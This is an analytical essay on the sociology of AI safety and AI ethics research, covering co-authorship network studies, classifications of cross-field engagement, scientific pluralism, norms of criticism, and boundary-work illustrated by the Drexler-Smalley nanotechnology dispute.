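Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the groups depends on very few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that 58.0% of these run through the best-connected 1% of authors, or about 46 people. The best-connected 5% are on 88.1% of the chains. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.)

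A few prolific people hold the whole network together, connecting safety researchers to one another much as they connect them to ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, 52.9% of the chains still run through the top 1% of authors and 86.4% through the top 5%. Shuffling only changes who counts as safety or ethics in the same network, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with the divide. With the real labels, the top 1% figure is 58%, so only about 5 percentage points are specific to the two groups.

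Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see how quickly the connections would disappear. After they removed 100 people, the share of chains through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so this would remove most or all of them, and the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels. After they removed 200, the share of chains through the top 5% had fallen to 50.8% in the real network and 47.5% with shuffled labels. These results don't suggest that contact between safety and ethics is unusually fragile.

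The AI safety community itself also relies on a few connectors. *What holds AI safety together*, an analysis by social science doctoral students, mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 prominent AI safety papers. Fewer than 10% of them had more than one affiliation across the papers, for example because they had moved from a university to a company. But when everyone was ranked by how often they lay on the shortest chains between others, this small group made up over 60% of the top quarter. The students chose the papers by hand, and readers objected that 200 was too few, so the exact shares may change. Relying on a few connectors also does not necessarily mean that a field is split into hostile camps.

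### How authors treat the other field

Co-authorship can't show whether people read or discuss work from the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in the text of the 3,555 papers they studied, 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety.

A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations that they call modes of engagement. The table covers 3,536 papers and excludes 19 whose full text was unavailable.

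| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. A typical example is a technical study of whether a ranking could have come from a fair sampling procedure. Its goal is fairness, and there is no reason for it to mention loss of control.

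In radical confrontation, authors reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. Raji and colleagues, for instance, argue that fears of losing control of AI assume the technology works, when many systems already in use don't do what their makers promise. On the safety side, one author rejects the project of building machines that are full ethical agents and wants stable, safe machines instead.

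In compartmentalised coexistence, authors use ideas from both fields but don't discuss how these fit together or conflict. For example, Huang and colleagues thought developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves, so they asked members of the public to deliberate about it and used the result to align a model. Their work combines a safety method with an ethics concern about participation, but it doesn't address what safety researchers fear most.

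Critical bridging requires authors to discuss the disagreement openly and find something both sides can share. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, describe how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" worsen conflict, then propose a vocabulary that both communities can use.

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but the numbers are small (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers). Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to be in each of the two modes with high integration. About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics at least once, compared with 25% of ethics papers that refer to safety. Most of these references are brief, so the papers still count as disengaged.

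"Radical confrontation" is a misleading name for some of the 32 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as an attempt to discredit the other side, and warn that it often turns into personal attacks. But the language model's classification was based only on high engagement and low integration, which also describes a courteous disagreement. One of their examples is a philosophical reply to people who deny that language models can hold beliefs. It argues that these arguments "rest on a mistake", a criticism philosophers make even of colleagues they are on good terms with. So probably fewer than 32 of the papers are hostile.

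"Disengagement" has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper on fair rankings doesn't show whether its authors refused to discuss extinction or never thought of it.

Even authors who engage with the other field rarely dismiss particular worries. Another language model analyzed the 163 papers not classified as disengaged and recorded 1,254 positions on specific risks and remedies. Authors endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in 1.4%, or about 17 cases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these labels against a human reader's, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

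### Shared subjects, and a missing one

Although the two fields have little contact, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain a model's decisions, where training data comes from, how systems perform when conditions change, and how people misuse AI.

Both groups also worry that tests may not measure what they are supposed to. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are tools meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it takes a sentence to be true. They found that a probe might instead respond to something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

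The fields meet most directly in work on human values. Around 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, for example by asking people what they want from an AI system, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A quarter deal with reward modelling, which tries to turn people's preferences into a score that a system can learn from, again compared with 10%. But both subjects are just as common in confrontational papers, where authors doubt, for instance, that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine.

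Robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, is almost entirely missing from this exchange. It appears in 20% of disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would address it, but none of them does, and neither does any of the 32 confrontational papers.

This result partly follows from the method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the language model that combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique does not make a paper integrate the fields. The paper also had to present these as the concerns of each field and connect them, and showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination was not enough. The rule is sensible, since otherwise any paper that mentioned both subjects would count. But an engineer who made a medical system more reliable for neglected groups of patients could serve both communities without discussing either,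 and the study would probably classify the resulting paper as disengagement. The study shows that robustness researchers seldom discuss the divide, but it can't establish whether their work is useful to only one side.

The language of the two fields also seems to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields' titles and abstracts from each year and found them increasingly similar, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. This may be because safety researchers are taking up social questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it may also be because more authors now write with the help of AI, which makes scientific prose sound alike.

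### How reliable the four categories are

The counts depend on a language model's judgement, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. At first, kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found them convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

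They may well have corrected some mistakes this way, because a model that has read a whole paper can notice a passage a person missed. But the higher figures don't come from independent judges, since people who have just read a fluent argument for a score are more likely to accept it. The first pair of figures better indicates how much a new reader would agree with the model, and it suggests that categories such as coexistence and bridging are quite hard to tell apart.

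The 272 papers included all 172 that the model had initially placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it had classed as disengaged. Even if the model had been right about all 100, a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the model would have been wrong about roughly 100 of the 3,373 papers it classed as disengaged, and the share of papers outside disengagement could be about 7.5% instead of 4.6%. The main finding would still hold, since over 90% of papers would be disengaged, but comparisons between groups of 32, 59 and 72 papers could change considerably.

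The ethics and safety papers also come from different kinds of sources. The ethics papers are everything that two conferences published, while most of the safety papers come from the websites of 35 organisations, including companies that do a lot of ordinary machine-learning research. One safety paper studies normalization and learning rates, which are technical settings that affect how well a system trains. There was no reason for it to discuss AI ethics. Conferences about the social effects of AI probably also attract more essays about what the field should care about, which would leave more room for both criticism and bridging. So the difference between 1.48% and 0.34% may reflect where the papers came from as much as which community is more combative.

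Neither study covers blog posts, forums or social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that confrontation is rarer in traditional publications than in online forums, where the angriest exchanges tend to happen. Reviewers and editors usually remove insults before a paper appears, so the groups could be quarrelling bitterly elsewhere even if their papers show little confrontation.

### What silence can mean

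Publication records can't show why two researchers don't work together. Suppose a fairness researcher and a safety researcher work in the same building for ten years and never write a paper together or cite each other. They may work on different problems. They may be indifferent, each assuming that the other has nothing useful to offer. Or they may be avoiding each other, perhaps because they expect an unpleasant argument or fear what their colleagues would think.

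Specialisation is an ordinary explanation for researchers writing mostly within their own group, and few people would worry if specialists in machine translation did the same. According to *Communities and Patterns of Scientific collaboration* (2010), scientists who choose partners in their own specialty strengthen their skills, get support for their views, and work together more easily because they share the same norms. Scientists can also look for partners who know things they don't, but this takes more effort.

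Research on gender shows how to separate preference from circumstance. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) divides the tendency to co-author with people of the same gender into several parts. Some of it arises because women are more common in certain subfields, so women there meet more potential co-authors who are women. Only what remains after such adjustments could reflect how people behave towards each other. Roytburg and Miller call their 83.1% evidence of "a powerful in-group preference", but they made no such adjustment. It would be difficult here because the groups are defined by subject, and most of the partners available to a researcher who studies jailbreaks will be safety researchers.

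Roytburg and Miller argue that because the subjects overlap so much, the barriers between the groups are probably more social and institutional than intellectual. This is plausible, since the communities have separate conferences and funders. But researchers can share a subject and still need different collaborators. One interpretability project may need people who can interview rejected loan applicants, while another may need people who can trace a network's computations.

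Other evidence could help distinguish the three explanations. If the separation comes mostly from specialisation, then two neighbouring subfields that have never quarrelled, such as computer vision and machine translation, should be about as separate when measured in the same way. Nobody has made this comparison for the 83.1%. If the separation comes from indifference, researchers should keep reinventing ideas that the other field already has, without citing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention this danger but do not count cases. Avoidance would be hardest to detect, because it consists of papers that people decided not to write. Researchers could ask about such decisions in surveys and interviews, and could also track the careers of people who do work with the other side.

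How much researchers lose by ignoring another group's work also depends on their subject. An auditor of hiring software loses little by ignoring theorems about agents. But an engineer who designs a test for deception could save months by learning why so many fairness benchmarks failed to measure fairness. And a fairness researcher who wants to know why a model treats two patients differently could use the interpretability tools that safety researchers have already built.

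## When having several approaches improves research

Research groups can learn from each other's work without adopting the same methods or priorities. An engineer can learn from failed fairness benchmarks, for example, and still work as an engineer. But people disagree about how much contact between groups is best. Under tolerance, each group works in its own way and leaves the others alone. Under interaction, the groups also borrow from and criticise each other. Under unity, all groups adopt one agenda and one set of standards. Tolerance and interaction are both forms of pluralism, the view that a field does better when it keeps several approaches. The present arrangement is closest to tolerance, since most ethics and safety papers don't discuss the other field.

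### Tolerance, interaction and unity

The philosopher Hasok Chang became a pluralist while studying the history of chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that a burning material gives off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier explained burning with oxygen instead, and his theory replaced theirs. Chang could not convince himself that the phlogiston theory was simply wrong, and he concluded that a science should cultivate several incompatible systems of practice at once.

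*Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) summarises the benefits that Chang expects from having several approaches. Some require only toleration. A field can pursue several approaches in case one proves wrong, as Kitcher's chemists failed to do. It can use different theories within one subject, as physicists use both classical and quantum mechanics, and it can serve aims that no single approach could serve. Chang also thinks having several good accounts of the same thing is a pleasure in itself. A bias audit and a theorem about agents can both bring such benefits even if the people who produce them never meet.

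Other benefits require researchers to interact, by combining approaches, competing with a rival or using a rival's results. Lavoisier used a rival's results when he repeated Joseph Priestley's experiments on a gas that was unusually good to breathe. Priestley had explained the gas using the theory of phlogiston, but Lavoisier called it oxygen and made it the centre of his own theory.

Kusch disputes Chang's reading of this history. He thinks the phlogiston chemists never had one coherent system, and that chemists of the time had strong reasons to side with Lavoisier, including reasons to trust the people who reported the results. If he is right, supporting phlogiston for longer would have taken effort for little gain. Pluralists therefore need some way to tell when an approach has been tried for long enough.

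Unity has advantages too. Researchers with shared standards can stop arguing about fundamentals and build on each other's results. Thomas Kuhn called this "normal science", and *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (Chang, 2024) contrasts the monism of normal science with Paul Feyerabend's pluralism. Unity also lets people pool their efforts, as in the Event Horizon Telescope, which combined signals from observatories around the world to produce the first picture of a black hole in 2019.

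Agreement among researchers also helps them influence people outside their field. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023) notes that the public is more likely to accept a claim when scientists agree on it, and that politicians and lobbyists use disagreement to undermine research. This matters for AI safety because many researchers in the field want new laws. A legislator who hears one expert call extinction the main danger and another call it a distraction has an excuse to do nothing.

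Agreement can be evidence too, but only if people reach it separately. Suppose 11 researchers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 75% of the time. If ten copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The telescope's scientists guarded against copying by dividing the imaging work among four teams that could not see each other's results. Galison and colleagues add that agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they all share a mistaken assumption. Four teams that declare a model safe after running the same flawed benchmark provide little more evidence than one team would.

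Some forms of unity leave room for many approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes John Dewey's 1938 view of the unity of science as a problem of coordination, in which many fields join "in common attack upon practical social problems". Climate science works somewhat like this. Research groups choose their own directions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combines their work into one account for governments. A recent report covered 14,000 papers. AI safety researchers could also produce a clear joint account without choosing a single agenda. But the people who write such a report have to agree on which papers contain good evidence.

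### How a well-connected group can drop the better option

Interaction seems obviously better than tolerance, since people who know more should choose better. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which a group can do worse because its members share all their results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with a story about doctors. An old drug cures 50% of patients, and everyone knows this. A new drug cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. They then repeat these steps:

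1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug the doctor thinks is better.
2. Each doctor looks at the results, and at those of the colleagues to whom the doctor is connected.
3. Each doctor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update their confidence in the new drug.

The process stops when all the doctors use the old drug or all are almost certain that the new one is better. Using the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so once every doctor has gone back to the old drug, the doctors get no more evidence that could change their minds, and the group is stuck with the worse treatment.

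This can easily happen, because a thousand patients are far too few to reveal such a small difference. Although the new drug is better, it will cure fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches, and 480 or fewer in one batch out of ten. A doctor who is 52% confident in the new drug and sees one batch with 480 cures will drop to 48% and switch to the old drug.

If all the doctors are connected, each misleading batch of results reaches everyone at once, and a run of them can turn the whole group against the new drug. If the doctors form a ring, in which each sees only two colleagues' results, a misleading batch reaches only three people. Others keep testing the new drug, and their results can eventually persuade those three to try it again. Zollman found that rings settled on the better drug more often, while fully connected groups, which see more data each round, decided faster.

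Experiments offer some support for this. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which groups looking for good solutions to a problem sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work.

### A narrow range and a high price

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the ring has an advantage only on hard problems. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage falls below two percentage points if the new drug cures 51% of patients, and disappears at 52.5% or more. These differences between the drugs are still small by ordinary standards. A conventional clinical trial would need roughly 3,000 patients to tell a cure rate of 52.5% from a known rate of 50%, and about two million for Zollman's 50.1%.

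The rings' advantage in accuracy is larger when each batch is small and smaller when the group is large. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, fully connected groups chose correctly in 99.1% of runs and rings in every run. But the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected groups. If a round took a month, the rings would need almost 165 years instead of 20 months, for a gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

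Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in this model where the ring chose correctly less often. They conclude that the effect is possible but that nobody should assume it is common in real science. Some parts of AI safety research resemble the hard cases. For example, few people work on the mathematical theory of agents, and there is little evidence about which of its ideas will prove useful. The resemblance is loose, though, because a doctor eventually sees whether a patient recovers, while a researcher who tests a model for deception may never learn whether the test missed something. Keeping researchers apart doesn't solve that problem, and the delay it causes would be unacceptable to anyone who shares Christiano's fear of a takeover within three years.

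Withholding data from researchers makes little sense when their problem is that they have too little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest keeping communication open and requiring more evidence before anyone accepts or abandons a theory. A group can also have some members keep testing an option after most others have lost interest.

### Keeping an option open for a while

These remedies all produce what Zollman calls transient diversity, in which a group tries several options for long enough to find the best one, then converges on it. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many measures that help groups solve problems work this way, whether they affect individual habits, conversations or the structure of the whole group. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* asks whether such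 diversity is what makes research efficient. Zollman now says that diversity helps with hard problems but has little value for easy ones, and that many ways to preserve it slow a group down or risk splitting it into opposed camps.

He also describes exploration as a public good. A researcher who tests an unpopular method bears the risk, but everyone benefits from the result, so researchers left to themselves will probably explore too little. Funders are better placed to correct this than anyone who tries to restrict communication. They can reserve part of a budget for methods that most experts doubt, and make these grants long enough to protect a laboratory that would otherwise have to follow the majority. When competent reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, a lottery among the sound ones avoids giving all the money to the safest. Researchers who take these grants risk their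 careers for the benefit of others, so it would be fair to compensate them. Companies could help by publishing what they learn after a delay, so that others don't abandon or repeat something a company has already tested.

Support for an unsuccessful method should end at some point, because the people working on it could be doing something else. In medicine the harm is more direct, since patients receive the worse drug. A funder could state in advance which results would end a programme and how long the programme has to produce better ones.

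AI may now reduce the diversity of research approaches. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, model a research project as a list of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt an assumption. The value of each decision can depend on other decisions. Simulated researchers improve their projects by changing one decision at a time, by copying a more successful colleague or by asking an AI system, which can advise on only some of the decisions.

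Recommending the same best practice to everyone helped only if the decisions it covered were fairly separate from the rest and researchers used the system in moderation. Otherwise the community converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that could be divided into similarly separate decisions. Advice fitted to each project helped under a wider range of conditions. Like Zollman's results, these come from simulated researchers. Still, if most safety researchers ask the same model how to test for deception, their tests will miss whatever its advice leaves out.

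### What useful criticism requires

The simulated doctors never argue about what counts as a cure. Real researchers do argue about such things, so they need to criticise each other's methods as well as share results. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed four conditions under which criticism makes a community's knowledge more reliable:

- **Venues:** the community has recognised places for criticism of evidence, methods and assumptions.
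- **Uptake:** people change their views over time in response to it.
- **Shared standards:** critics can appeal to publicly known standards that the people they criticise also accept.
- **Equality of intellectual authority:** arguments count for their merits. Expertise can give a person more authority, but wealth and institutional power should not.

The best evidence on whether AI safety research meets these conditions comes from a study that Bo and colleagues published in August 2026. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them to learn how researchers in different disciplines value human research, by which they mean collecting data directly from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork.

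Bo and colleagues asked the 93 about four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions by AI, and human extinction. Respondents rated how large each risk was, combining likelihood and severity, and how likely the harm was to have already appeared. They also rated the usefulness of four ways to study each risk. For extinction, the methods ranged from tracing a model's internal mechanisms to interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems.

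Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about the size of the risks, and rated biased decisions and extinction as larger than the other two. Governance researchers rated the harms about half a point more imminent on a five-point scale. There was no sign of a deep split over which risks are serious, but with 32 people in the largest group, a moderate disagreement about size could easily have gone undetected.

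Respondents differed more over methods. For a large, current risk such as biased decisions, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers also preferred human methods, but only by 0.42 points. For extinction, the preference estimated from the same statistical model was 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and only 0.09 among technical ones. Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

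Bo and colleagues warn that technical methods could crowd out every other way of knowing, but their figures suggest a milder problem. Researchers in all disciplines thought human research would be more useful in their work than their current practice reflects, and they rated lack of time and money as the biggest barriers. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000. Technical researchers were no more worried than sociotechnical ones about whether human studies are useful or robust, but they were much less sure how to carry them out.

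Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They probably missed researchers who have no interest in the other side, so the survey may overstate agreement. Only seven of the 93 participants worked in industry. The interviewees chose to take part, and most had some experience of human research or something close to it. Bo and colleagues think the sceptics they missed would have made the differences larger, which is likely but untested. Bo and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because they all do human research.

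### How AI safety research measures up

AI safety research partly meets the condition that there be venues for criticism. People can criticise research at ethics conferences, at machine-learning conferences and on online forums, but a criticism on a safety forum may never reach an ethics researcher. Interviewees liked the idea of a joint conference, but one said attempts at exchange "didn't quite work this year", and another said safety still dominated because its groups "have money and presence".

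Uptake of criticism is harder to judge, because researchers can cite their critics without changing their own work. In explainable AI, developers assumed that people would work better with a system that gave reasons for its answers. Later experiments with users showed that explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much and make worse decisions. Safety researchers could avoid a similar mistake by testing with people earlier, and there are signs that some do. Bo and colleagues report a recent increase in large experiments on flattery and emotional dependence. An interviewee who reviews grants saw more openness to sociotechnical work, but thought the field did not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

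Shared standards are the weakest point when several approaches coexist. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is "easier to manipulate than quantitative". A sociotechnical researcher replied, in effect, that asking ten people careful questions can teach a great deal. But a technical researcher in industry also attacked colleagues' "obsession with a single metric", and researchers who favoured human studies complained that many were badly designed. People in different disciplines can therefore recognise some of the same faults, which gives them a basis for common standards.

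Some interviewees also described unequal authority. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student planned to fit social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research, because the adviser cared only about benchmarks and more capable AI. A manager at a non-profit objected that people trust company research because they assume companies employ the best scientists. Another student thought the safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia. We can't tell from seventeen volunteers how common such experiences are. But even good conferences can't help the field learn from criticisms that students are afraid to make.

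### Conflicting standards and conflicting priorities

Two groups with conflicting priorities can divide a budget and still recognise each other's successes. A researcher who cares most about preventing extinction can accept that an audit has found bias in a hiring system, even if they would rather spend the money elsewhere. But if the groups disagree about what counts as evidence, one group's success may look like a failure to the other, and more research may not resolve the disagreement.

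Suppose a company retrains a chatbot to flatter its users less. An engineer compares thousands of answers from before and after, and finds that flattery has fallen by 80%. A social scientist interviews 20 users and finds that they still treat the chatbot's approval as a reason to go ahead with bad plans. The engineer thinks 20 interviews prove nothing, while the social scientist thinks the engineer is measuring the wrong thing. Each can produce more of the same evidence for years without persuading the other, and a regulator still has to decide whether the problem is fixed.

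Priestley and Lavoisier reached this kind of impasse over the red powder that mercury forms in air. When heated, the powder turned back into mercury and gave off gas. Priestley held that a careful experimenter would always find some "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) in the gas. Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on contaminated equipment or materials. They needed a good experiment to settle the question, but they could not agree on which experiments were good without first agreeing on the answer. In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration that water is a compound, and reported the weights of its components to eight decimal places. The demonstration convinced many of those present, but many phlogiston chemists doubted both the interpretation and the precision.

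The dispute eventually subsided. Richard Kirwan, who had developed perhaps the most complete version of the phlogiston theory, gave it up in 1791 because he knew of no clear and decisive experiment that supported one of its central claims. Priestley accepted parts of Lavoisier's chemistry, the last of them in 1796, more than 20 years after the experiments on mercury. Kusch thinks that chemists also needed grounds for trusting the people who did the experiments, since they could not repeat everything themselves. The engineer and the social scientist might make more progress if they designed one study together and agreed in advance what each result would mean. They could measure the chatbot's answers, watch what users do with them, and interview those who still follow bad advice.

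### A common code

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a proposal published in July 2026, would give the whole field written standards. It distinguishes ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, usually on average, from safety research, which has to show what a system won't do, even in the worst case. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most of AI, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. The proposal sets out a code of eight principles and a rubric for scoring papers. It also has four levels of disclosure, because publishing every detail of a dangerous capability could do harm. The code is meant to let outsiders check researchers' claims about safety, not to certify that a system is safe.

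The evidence that the field needs such a code is preliminary. Keivan Navaie, who proposed it, ran a pilot study of ten papers on technical topics such as red-teaming and interpretability. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie takes this as a sign that independent checks are rare. That may be true, but a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite replications that no one has done yet. A fairer test would look for such checks in the years after publication.

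Bo and colleagues object that standards imposed from above can shut out researchers who work differently, and this objection applies to any common code. They also warn of "human-washing", where researchers add a few human participants for appearances. A scored list of principles could encourage similar behaviour. Navaie includes seven measures against gaming the scores, but nobody has tried them across the field.

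The code also draws heavily on the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants, where the worst case matters most. Someone who audits a hiring system may care just as much about averages, because the harm is that qualified women are, on average, less likely to get an interview. A researcher who interviews rejected applicants about how they understood a decision can't repeat those conversations the way an engineer reruns a test.

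A narrower agreement might avoid most of this. Both communities could require researchers to say how they reached a result and to let someone outside the team check it, while each discipline decides what a proper check involves. Another team could rerun the hiring audit's comparison on the same data, and a second researcher could check whether the interview transcripts support the conclusions.

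## How seeking legitimacy leads a field to exclude people

Standards for good research also help determine who counts as a researcher. Universities can't hire in every subject and funders can't check every claim, so both rely partly on a field's reputation. People in a new field therefore have reason to care who else uses its name.

### Boundary-work

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice and what they gain from it, whereas philosophers have long looked for a property that sets science apart. In what Gieryn called boundary-work, scientists credit science with certain qualities, such as careful experiment, and describe some other activity as lacking them.

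The qualities scientists claim for science depend on the rival. John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures in Victorian London, wanted more money and authority for science. When his rival was the Church, he presented science as factual and useful. He even encouraged an experiment to test whether a hospital's death rate fell after the nation prayed for it. When his rivals were engineers, who had built steam engines with little help from universities, he presented science as pure theory. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical.

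Scientists can use boundary-work to take over a subject from another profession, or to avoid blame for what other people do with their results. They can also use it against rivals in their own field, by calling them "pseudo" or "amateur". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The phrenologist George Combe held that anybody could check such claims. The anatomists replied that only specialists could, and they won. Gieryn expected to find the same style of argument between specialties within science.

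*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) describes the newcomers' side. In this theory, a movement is an organised group whose ideas conflict with what its field expects. Movements are inevitably political because their members want posts, money and attention that other people have. They are more likely to arise when high-status researchers are unhappy with the field's direction, and more likely to succeed when they have resources, places to meet recruits, and a way of presenting their ideas that appeals to people already in the field.

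People in AI safety knew this theory early. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel, one of its inventors, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Frickel said the theory was still under development but might one day serve as something like a recipe for changing a field. He thought scientists were largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because an idea also needs people to organise support for it.

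### Why disown a neighbour

Together, these theories suggest an argument for why a young field would exclude people:

1. A young field needs recognition from outsiders such as established scientists, funders and governments.
2. Outsiders know little about the field, so its least respectable members affect how they judge everyone in it.
3. Members therefore gain by disowning those people, especially the ones with whom they might be confused.

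Suppose a funder would approve 80% of proposals from researchers it trusts and 10% of those from people it considers cranks. It thinks a quarter of a new field are cranks but can't tell which, so it approves 62.5% of all proposals. A researcher who could prove they were not a crank would raise their chance of approval by 17.5 percentage points. If the funder thought only 1% of the field were cranks, the gain would be less than one point. If it could already tell the two groups apart, proof would make no difference.

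The argument therefore predicts more exclusion where outsiders easily confuse two groups, and less once outsiders can tell the groups apart. It also predicts resistance, because the people whom the field disowns lose 52.5 points. The argument holds even if the funder is wrong about who is a crank, so a field can also disown someone whose ideas are good but sound bad.

### Nanotechnology without its founder

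In 1986 K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with his book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would put other molecules together with atomic precision. They could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and he warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth.

The chemist Richard Smalley read the book in 1991 and later said it had started his work in the subject. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, and became a leading advocate of a national research programme, which the Clinton administration launched in 2000. Smalley's nanotechnology was mostly chemistry and new materials, but the public used the same word for his carbon tubes and Drexler's self-copying machines.

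*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two scientists, which dealt largely with chemistry. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would instead hold whole molecules in the right position until they reacted. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together seldom produces the desired reaction. He said a machine would need something like an enzyme to get that reaction, and that known enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler pointed to his published calculations, but he had no working assembler.

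The letters were also about reputation. Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from it. In the last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible.

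The letters appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, but almost nothing for Drexler's programme. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, reproduced a comment about the bill, according to which neither "the legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had wanted to play with his "futuristic sci-fi notions".

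Yet Drexler had probably helped create the programme's audience. The New Atlantis (2004), which sided with him, claimed that the politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not stain-resistant trousers. Granqvist and Laurila, who studied the American field from 1986 to 2005, found that popular movements prepare the public for a new science by telling stories about it. When scientists then use the same popular ideas, they find it harder to keep outsiders from interfering.

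Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, gives Drexler's supporters some of the blame. He wrote for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk. In his view, the supporters sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the chemists they needed to recruit. He saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue reportedly changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. (The source for this is a cryonicist.)

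Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this mattered, since both fields may have grown slowly because their central claims were doubtful. This is also the main problem with using Drexler's case as evidence, because a chemist who thought assemblers were impossible would have opposed funding them even if no schoolchild had heard of them. Smalley objected to both the science and the publicity, and we can't tell from the letters which mattered more to him.

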